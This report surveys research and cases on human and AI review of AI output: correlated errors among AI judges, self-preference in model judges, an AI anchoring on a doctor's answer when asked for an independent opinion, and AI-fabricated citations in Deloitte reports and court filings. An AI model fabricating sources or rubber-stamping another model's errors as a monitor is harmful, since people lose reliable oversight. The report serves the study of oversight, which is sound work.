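
A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same claim 1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten AI "judges", models that assess other models' output. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. At that correlation, both models in the example would be wrong about the same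 claim 2.9% of the time, almost three times as often as with independent mistakes.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If the correlation between each pair is r, then k judges are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about three and a half. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even worse exchange rate, as its title indicates.

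Using the best models, or models from rival companies, doesn't remove the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including ones from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their mistakes, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable.

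Nobody has established why different models make the same mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, so if most web pages misdescribe what a court decided, two models may well learn the same wrong description. They may also read in similar ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found them wrong in the same places. It suggests that both may read too literally or miss unwritten conventions, but its data can't distinguish between the possible explanations. Models also tend to favour their own writing. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, this preference has grown stronger in newer models. A firm should at least avoid having a model review its own draft.

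The simplest reason two models make the same mistake is that neither has seen the source. A reviewer that has only the draft can judge whether a citation looks right, and invented citations usually do. A model that is given the loan agreement and told to look for anything that could trigger early repayment may well find clause 14, even if the drafting model skipped it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judging models on a small set of trusted examples to see which mistakes they share. A database lookup is better than another model for checking whether a reference exists, because it doesn't depend on any model's memory.

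### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cost $290,000, according to Fortune (2025). After it came out in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in it and alerted the media.

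A journalist then sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors in the report, which the department later released with other letters and emails. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article under the wrong title to justify a principle of software design. According to the journalist's email, that article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article, says that the revised version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

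Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case for formatting purposes and to complete and format citations. Completing a citation means supplying missing facts, and summarising a judgment means making a claim about the law. Nobody checked this work properly, perhaps because it sounded clerical. Deloitte later had to correct the case summary as well.

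The employment department complained that Deloitte had called the errors poorly transcribed citations without telling it that AI had caused them. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, because much of the work was an analysis of the computer system. If so, it is unclear why the report cited the dozen sources that were removed. Correcting the report also took more than one attempt. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review before the firm sent the new version in September 2025, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page shows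 that the department had to replace that version with another corrected one in February 2026.

Deloitte soon faced a similar complaint in Canada. In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the province cited research papers that didn't exist. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by the plan's recommendations.

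Large law firms have made the same kind of mistake. While defending the AI company Anthropic, Latham & Watkins filed an expert's statement in which Anthropic's own chatbot had got a paper's title and authors wrong (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*). In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge for about three dozen errors, according to *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (Blaze News, 2026).

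These are probably not the only cases, because few organisations check everything. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey of people whose organisations use generative AI, in which only 27% said employees review all AI-generated content before using it.

### What courts expect from lawyers

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before using it in their work. The court called on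 managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure people comply.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the 2024 ethics opinion that allows lighter checking of some legal tools, is more flexible. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion gives no number for how much to check. It does require managers to set clear policies on AI use. The opinion is advisory, and some courts are stricter about briefs. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes a federal appeals court as saying that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

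Lawyers also have to check the facts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, New Mexico's highest court found that ChatGPT had invented police testimony in the appeal. A legal database wouldn't have helped, because the testimony had to be checked against the trial record.

Some people rely on AI without meaning to. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court in London, apparently because an AI answer appeared during an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, in which two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

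Opponents and judges can't be counted on to catch what the author missed. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal in which one side cited two nonexistent cases and the other side didn't notice. In another case, after a law clerk used AI, a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing a nonexistent decision and made-up excerpts of legislation. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court took the case away from the judge in October 2026.

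Penalties for lawyers vary a great deal.

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204.38 in total | Vaquill |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York | Kept citing fake cases after warnings | The client lost the case; the lawyer owes $38,877.59 | Greenberg Traurig |
| Fireworks lawsuit, Sixth Circuit | Filed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | $15,000 each for two lawyers | Straight Arrow News |
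| AI-assisted briefs, Kansas | One used ChatGPT; three signed without checking | $12,000 in total | Straight Arrow News |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | Failed to disclose AI use when correcting errors | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Vaquill |

Several of these courts punished what the lawyers did after someone found the errors. In *Lnu*, the judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised. Other lawyers have faced consequences beyond financial penalties. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience who announced his resignation in court after filing a brief with fabricated quotations.

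### Have penalties reduced the problem?

Early sanctions didn't stop AI-fabricated citations from becoming more common in court filings. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, and the case became famous. Vaquill counted the American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and found four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

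The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, by then, 117 in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The *Nature* report found that the newest models almost never invent academic references, which supports his explanation. If he is right, the number of cases would have fallen even without court fines.

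Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases in 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 in January 2026, so he must have found more than 200 of the older cases since then. He will probably find more from recent quarters too.

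Even a complete list of decisions couldn't show whether lawyers had become more careful. The number of known cases is

filings written with AI × share with a fabrication × share that someone catches and a court writes about

and nobody knows any of the three. Known cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. That could mean that AI use stayed the same and lawyers filed 19% fewer fabrications. It could also mean that AI use rose by half while the share with a fabrication fell by 46%. Or perhaps nothing changed except that courts caught or wrote about fewer of them.

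People may well be catching a smaller share of bad AI citations than before. An invented case is fairly easy to expose because nobody can find it, but a false description of a real case looks fine until someone reads the case. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of bad citations caught will fall faster than the total number.

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, and that he doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. He could be right, given how many lawsuits there are, but that is a bold conclusion to draw from a list that covers only "cases where people got caught", as he told Hiltzik in 2025.

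Fines also may not deter much. Vaquill puts the median at $3,000 among the American lawyer cases with a recorded dollar figure. Ten hours of reading for a 60-citation brief would cost $5,750 at $575 an hour, the rate the court in *Flycatcher* accepted for the lawyer who exposed the fake cases. A lawyer who thought only about fines would skip the reading, though most also have to think about their reputation, licence and the client's case.

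A fairer test of penalties would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups can use the same models, but judges tend to be more lenient with people who have no lawyer. If penalties work, the number of fabrication cases should fall faster among lawyers. Even then, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings to find the fabrications that courts miss.

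Researchers have already done something like this for biomedical papers, on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in which researchers searched four databases for the titles of 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, lead author Maxim Topaz says that an AI app once put a fake citation into one of his own papers, and that it got through several layers of peer review before one editor noticed. An audit like this would find many fabrications that courts never hear about, but it would still have passed the real cases in the Delaware brief,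 however badly the lawyer had described them.

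## Arranging the review so that it is a real check

A firm can have a person review every AI output and still catch few errors. How many a reviewer catches depends partly on how the firm sets up the review, including who does it, what they see first and how long they have. Any of these arrangements can become a formality, and there is usually evidence when one does.

### What audit firms say they do

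For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed seven audit partners, four auditors and managers, two technology specialists and one person from a professional body. Most worked at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). One of these firms is building processes in which AI does the first pass on tests that involve many documents, such as tests of operating expenses, and then sends the results to an auditor for review. More than 10,000 people in 14 countries already use the firm's AI platform.

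Using a tool is generally optional. An audit manager who doesn't use one has to explain why, and the firm treats the explanation as feedback for improving the tool. A partner responsible for technology said that tools often become compulsory only several years after launch, and that some never do because audits vary too much.

When a tool is optional, an auditor who distrusts it can do the work another way. The choice may be limited in practice, though, because a manager who is short of time might find it easier to use the tool than to justify avoiding it.

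The people interviewed knew about automation bias and thought they could manage it by giving AI narrow tasks, training staff and leaving decisions to auditors. But they were describing their own firms, which have invested heavily in the tools. Seethamraju and Hecimovic didn't observe any reviews of AI outputs or measure how many errors reviewers caught. They say the firms' view may be optimistic and that researchers should also ask others, including the companies being audited.

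### Who answers for a missed error

Regulators agree with the firms that the auditor stays responsible. In July 2026, staff at India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), set out ten principles for using technology in audits. *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026) calls the auditor's responsibility "non-delegable" and says an auditor can't blame a tool for a wrong conclusion. It warns that fluent, well-presented output invites automation bias, and that relying on it indiscriminately may breach an auditor's ethical duty of competence and due care. The paper is staff guidance, and its disclaimer says it is not a standard or a policy.

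The FRC likewise said in March 2026 that accountability for AI tools and audit quality remains unchanged. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board is giving more detailed advice in four guides on AI tools, the first of which it published in November. The guide on how audit teams should use and oversee the tools should appear during 2027, and none of the four will add new requirements.

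Clear responsibility matters when something goes wrong, because someone has to answer to investors. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether it also makes people check more carefully, using 96 doctors in China in four groups of 24. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis of each and could then change their own.

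| What the doctors were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| They bore all of it | 59.6% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling doctors they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. The groups were small, so the true effect could be anything from a nine-point fall to a ten-point rise. Doctors with shared responsibility scored lower, which could also be due to chance, but their confidence was clearly a worse guide to whether they were right.

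Reminders shown when a doctor and the AI disagreed raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases. But doctors who got the reminders also changed their answers more often than the control group, so some of the gain may have come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. When a doctor and the AI agreed, the software went straight to the next case, so a mistake they shared would have gone uncaught. Liu and Wu also warn that people may come to ignore the reminders.

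Responsibility has become a formality when one person approves more items than anyone could have reviewed. A partner who signs off 900 AI-tested items in an afternoon is accountable for all of them but can't have looked at many. It is also a bad sign if nobody at the firm can remember tracing a missed error back to a review and changing how the review works.

### Who should review

An expert reviewer is more likely to recognise a wrong answer, but costs more and may also reject right ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, novices followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than experts did. But novices also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and trusting the AI improved their overall accuracy. A firm that looked only at average accuracy might conclude that novices are good reviewers, even though they miss more of the AI's errors.

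Job titles are a rough guide to expertise, so a firm could choose reviewers by having candidates judge a few items without the AI tool. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed five datasets in which the same people made decisions with and without AI, on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and deepfake videos. People who did well alone also did well with AI advice.

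The choice of reviewer is a formality when the firm gives the job to whoever is free. One warning sign is a reviewer who can't describe what a wrong output would look like. Another is a reviewer who never changes anything. This could mean that the tool is good, so the firm should compare people who review similar work. Suppose most reviewers correct about 3% of outputs and one has corrected none of the last 200. An equally careful reviewer would have such a run only about 0.2% of the time.

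### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has seen an answer may find it hard to think of a different one. The remedy is to have the reviewer form a view first. The better audit teams described by the AFM did this when they assessed fraud risks before asking a tool what they had missed. This takes extra time, and the reviewer may cling to a first view that is wrong.

Judging first is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues ran an early test with AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements that were right 75% of the time.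 Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| Share of answers naming the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little less than half of the damage from the AI's mistakes. But it didn't improve overall accuracy, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have become more willing to reject the AI's suggestions, whether good or bad.

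The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly. People found all of them more complex to use than an immediate suggestion, and forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a firm that picks a review screen because its staff like it may pick a bad one.

More recent evidence from doctors suggests that the order may not matter much when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap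 of about ten points. However, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after excluding doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. A review is meant to catch the cases where deferring is a bad strategy, which are hard to see in average scores. Recording the reviewer's answer before they see the AI's reveals some of these cases, because the scores before and after can be compared. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

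The trial also found that the AI probably anchored on the doctor's diagnoses when asked for a second opinion. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case. Its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An auditor who wants an independent answer from a tool should keep their own opinion out of the prompt.

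Doing the whole task twice would take too much time. For most audit work, it is probably enough to form a brief view first, such as by spending five minutes listing what a summary should cover.

People can easily fake this step, for instance by running the tool in another window and copying its answer. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. In an audit file, the clues would be first views that appear seconds before the reviewer opens the output, repeat its phrases or never differ from it.

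### Questions, explanations and warnings

A less demanding option is to show the output immediately and ask the reviewer a question about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people in the UK and US review AI plans and drafts for five pieces of work, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan. Another had to say what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a control group got no questions.

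The people asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the only significant difference was between them and the people who got the what-if question. Neither question did significantly better than no question, although according to the abstract, asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. In one analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the people asked about assumptions gave accurate feedback less often than the control group. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, but the group that got it accepted the most faulty drafts.

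These were general questions. A reviewer can easily answer yes to "Is this summary complete?" without opening the source, but would need to check the loan agreement to answer "Which clause would let the bank demand early repayment, and what limit does it set?" None of these studies tested questions that specific, but they are practical because a supervisor can mark the answers right or wrong.

Explanations also have a mixed record. In the tutoring experiment, as in Kim and colleagues' study, written reasoning made people more likely to accept both right and wrong suggestions. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, explanations helped expert dermatologists no more than plain advice did. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that may explain these results. In that research, explanations prevented blind acceptance only if they made checking the advice easier or more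 worthwhile than trusting it.

Warnings are easy to issue, but there is little sign that they work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the evidence as "weak and mixed". In one study it cites, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the particular false information they saw. The paper also points out that organisations often promote a tool as reliable while warning people to check it. An audit firm does something similar when it announces that a tool has passed certification and then asks staff to stay sceptical of its output.

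Questions and warnings become less effective as reviewers get used to them. If 50 reviewers have all typed "no issues noted" in the same box, the firm should change the question.

### What the reviewer writes down

NFRA wants audit files to show which tool processed a particular balance and how far a person reviewed the result. Recording this takes longer than ticking a box or signing, but a signature proves only that someone signed, while a detailed record gives a second person something to test.

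A detailed proposal appeared in November 2026. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, set out a protocol with four stages:

1. The accountant records a conclusion, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The AI's answer stays hidden until this is done.
2. The AI gives its conclusion, with a source for each claim and a list of missing information and unsettled assumptions.
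3. The accountant answers three questions: whether they agree, what evidence one of them used and the other didn't, and where their reasoning differs.
4. The accountant writes and signs a final conclusion, which goes into the record with everything from the earlier stages.

If a claim is contested or lacks support, the accountant must record it as an exception and then deal with it, accept it with a reason, or withhold the conclusion. In an invented example, a lender has loans of 1,000,000. It expects 3% of them to default and to lose 40% of the money on those that do, so the expected loss is 12,000. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has established whether the forecasts behind it are adequate. The accountant therefore records the 12,000 but withholds any professional conclusion about it. An ordinary sign-off box has no place to record that the calculation is correct but the adequacy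 of the forecasts is unresolved.

The protocol is a proposal that no accountant has yet used in a trial. Huang and colleagues say that it might take up scarce time, become a formality or make people more attached to an initial mistake. Their software can check that the steps were done in order and that no field was left blank, but not whether the evidence is true or the reasoning sound. The trial they have outlined would have every participant make a first estimate, so it couldn't show whether that stage helps.

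Most reviews don't need this much paperwork. For a routine output, the reviewer could note which document they opened, which passage they compared and what they changed. This might take two minutes, and a supervisor can check the note against the same passage. Records written for show tend to repeat the same sentence from file to file. They may also all be timestamped the evening before the deadline, or show every exception accepted for the same reason.

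### When a second person looks

Having two people review everything nearly doubles the cost. Berger and colleagues studied a cheaper arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers tested this retrospectively, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments to calculate what would have happened if people's unaided answers had been combined in this way.

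The result was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and in about a third on average. That is roughly one extra correct decision for every seven second opinions.

When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than having one person consider the advice, because the two methods settle disagreements differently.

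| When the first person and the AI disagreed | One person considers the AI's advice | A second person decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Accepted its answer 34% of the time | Chose its answer 71% of the time |
| AI was wrong | Rejected its answer 80% of the time | Rejected its answer 47% of the time |

People who have already formed a view tend to stick to it, which protects them from bad advice but also stops them from using good advice. A second reviewer has no such attachment, but the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

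The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. In 100 decisions, the arrangement would avoid about eight mistakes on cases where the AI was right and add nearly three on cases where it was wrong. It is therefore no longer worthwhile if accepting an AI error does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI. That might well be true in an audit, because wrongly overruling a tool that has cleared an invoice leads to an unnecessary test, while accepting a wrong clearance can leave a misstatement in the accounts.

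An audit firm could reduce this risk by requiring the second person to look at outside evidence, such as the carrier's delivery record, before settling a disagreement. It could also send that person a random sample of the cases where the first reviewer and the AI agreed, since no one rechecks those cases under the basic arrangement.

A senior person is most useful as the second reviewer. Pairing a weak first reviewer with a strong second one was 17 points more accurate than giving the weak reviewer AI advice, while pairing two weak reviewers was about a point less accurate than the AI advice. The second reviewer sees only a minority of cases, so a firm can afford to use someone expensive.

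This design depends on the second reviewer not knowing what the others decided. In many offices, the second reviewer receives a file that already shows the AI's answer and a colleague's approval, so disagreeing means contradicting both. If the second reviewer has agreed with the first every time for a year, the second review probably isn't adding an independent opinion.

### How much time the reviewer has

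Firms buy AI tools partly to save time, and shortening the review is an easy way to do that. NFRA warns against letting an efficiency gain "compress the time available for review and challenge".

Reviewers may need more time when a tool prepares the work. Suppose a junior auditor used to spend four hours preparing a workpaper and a manager spent 30 minutes reviewing it. A tool now prepares it in ten minutes. If the manager still gets 30 minutes, perhaps nobody reads the contracts and invoices that the junior used to read. The firm could give the manager 90 minutes and still save nearly three hours.

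Time is the easiest part of a review to monitor because software logs it. A 40-page lease takes about 80 minutes to read at two minutes a page. If a reviewer opened the AI's summary at 2.00 and approved it at 2.06, they didn't read the lease, though they may have checked two or three cited clauses. Whether that was enough depends on what the firm asked for. If its method relies on someone reading the whole document, as in the FRC's board-minutes example, the reviewer didn't do the required check.

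Approval time doesn't reliably show how carefully someone reviewed an output. A reviewer may approve quickly because they worked on the same lease last year, or slowly because they left the file open over lunch. Setting a minimum time would mostly teach people to wait before clicking. It makes more sense for a supervisor to pick some of the fastest approvals and ask the reviewers what they compared with what. If a reviewer rushed because they had 60 more to do by five o'clock, the firm should change the workload before it blames the reviewer.

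### Can juniors check work they never learned to do?

All these arrangements need someone who can recognise a mistake. Today's senior auditors learned to do that partly by testing invoices and reading contracts themselves, and AI tools are now taking over that work.

One partner interviewed by Seethamraju and Hecimovic said that juniors' skills in repetitive tasks could become obsolete without harm, because juniors are learning so many new technical skills. But the same partner also saw a dilemma, because auditors need experience of the manual work, and if the firm also gives AI the tasks that involve judgement, they will lose experience of those too. Several others worried that juniors who lose interest in mundane work would become complacent.

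The researchers didn't observe any loss of competence, but say it may be too early to see one. They cite three troubling studies of older software. In one, novices who had to explore on their own identified more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. In another, junior auditors at a Big Four firm felt they were better auditors because the software made their tasks easy to complete. In the third, people who had been doing a task with a system could no longer do it without the system.

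A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues provides more direct evidence about AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. After their clinics began using AI, doctors working without it found such growths less often than they had before. Berger and colleagues cite the study as a reason to worry about lost skills.

The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to AI at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. Spotting a growth on a moving image also depends on quick visual attention, which may fade and return faster than an understanding of revenue contracts. These doctors had learned the skill before AI arrived, so the study provides little evidence about juniors who never learn it, and they may be worse off.

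The interviews are consistent with the colonoscopy study. Partners may see no decline because nobody asks their staff to work without the tool. We know the doctors' results because they still did some examinations without AI and someone counted what they found.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) gives little support to the idea that reviewing AI output teaches people to check. The experiment randomly assigned 552 US adults to different ways of practising on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer before the evidence, and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better and, if anything, slightly worse. However, the AI was always right during practice, so nobody had a chance to catch it making a mistake.

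Before juniors review a tool's work, they need to know which document would prove an output wrong and what that document normally looks like. Being able to explain how to run the tool isn't enough. But they don't need to master every task the tool has taken over, any more than they need to add up long columns of figures by hand.

The obvious way to teach this is to keep some of the work manual. If a tool tests 400 expense items, a junior could test a random 20 of them from the original documents before seeing its results. At 15 minutes each, that takes five hours. The junior gets practice, and the firm gets 20 independent answers to compare with the tool's, including some for items the tool passed.

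## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

In real work, nobody knows how many errors a review has missed, so researchers plant errors in AI output and count how many of them people correct. In most of these experiments, people left many of the errors in place. Experiments with auditors have also found that they make the opposite mistake of discounting sound AI advice.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

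Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had wrongly been marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four of its five answers right, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one right answer, which deserved a 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

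The researchers measured the "fairness gap", the difference between the teacher's mark and the fair one. If the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Average fairness gap | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

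When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and experience. Without this adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error, though. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.39 points away from the fair one, even though a list on the page showed which answers were right. Teachers did worse on the lenient marks, whether they thought an AI or a colleague had given them. Much of the error seems to come from seeing any mark first, so a firm would probably have the same problem when a person prepares the work.

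Co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers deferred to a harsh AI because people read strictness as competence. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

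The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and no detectable effect on the others. Monash Business School emphasizes these differences, but Goulas and colleagues warn that some of them are uncertain. Still, it would be unwise to assume the people who know the most about AI are the best at checking its output.

This was a survey about an imaginary student. Each teacher marked one piece of work in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. No group marked the work without seeing a mark first, so the experiment can't show how much better the teachers would have done alone.

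### Puzzles with a chatbot available

Unlike the teachers, who had to review the mark they were given, people in three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) could choose whether to consult an AI. They worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

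Some participants worked alone, and others had ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with ChatGPT opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident in their answers than people without the chatbot (77% against 65%), although it was wrong about half the time.

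Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The term may be too strong, because the experiments recorded people's answers but not their thoughts. Someone who worked out on their own that the ball costs 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot give the same answer, would count as having surrendered. Comparing how many puzzles people got right with and without the chatbot is safer.

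| Share of puzzles solved correctly | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

By this measure, a wrong chatbot lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points in the first experiment. That is a serious drop, but much smaller than one would expect from the 80% figure.

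In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without these incentives. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

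But rewards and feedback also helped people working without the chatbot, so motivated people lost more by deferring to a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, the rewarded group still scored about 19 points below what they could do alone, compared with 12 points for the others.

The participants weren't professionals, and the puzzles had no source documents to check. The best way to catch an error was to redo the calculation, which is more like recomputing a growth rate than confirming a shipment.

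### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, ordinary medical references or both. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got recommendations without errors.

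Doctors with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some of the errors probably did no harm because the doctors didn't see them.
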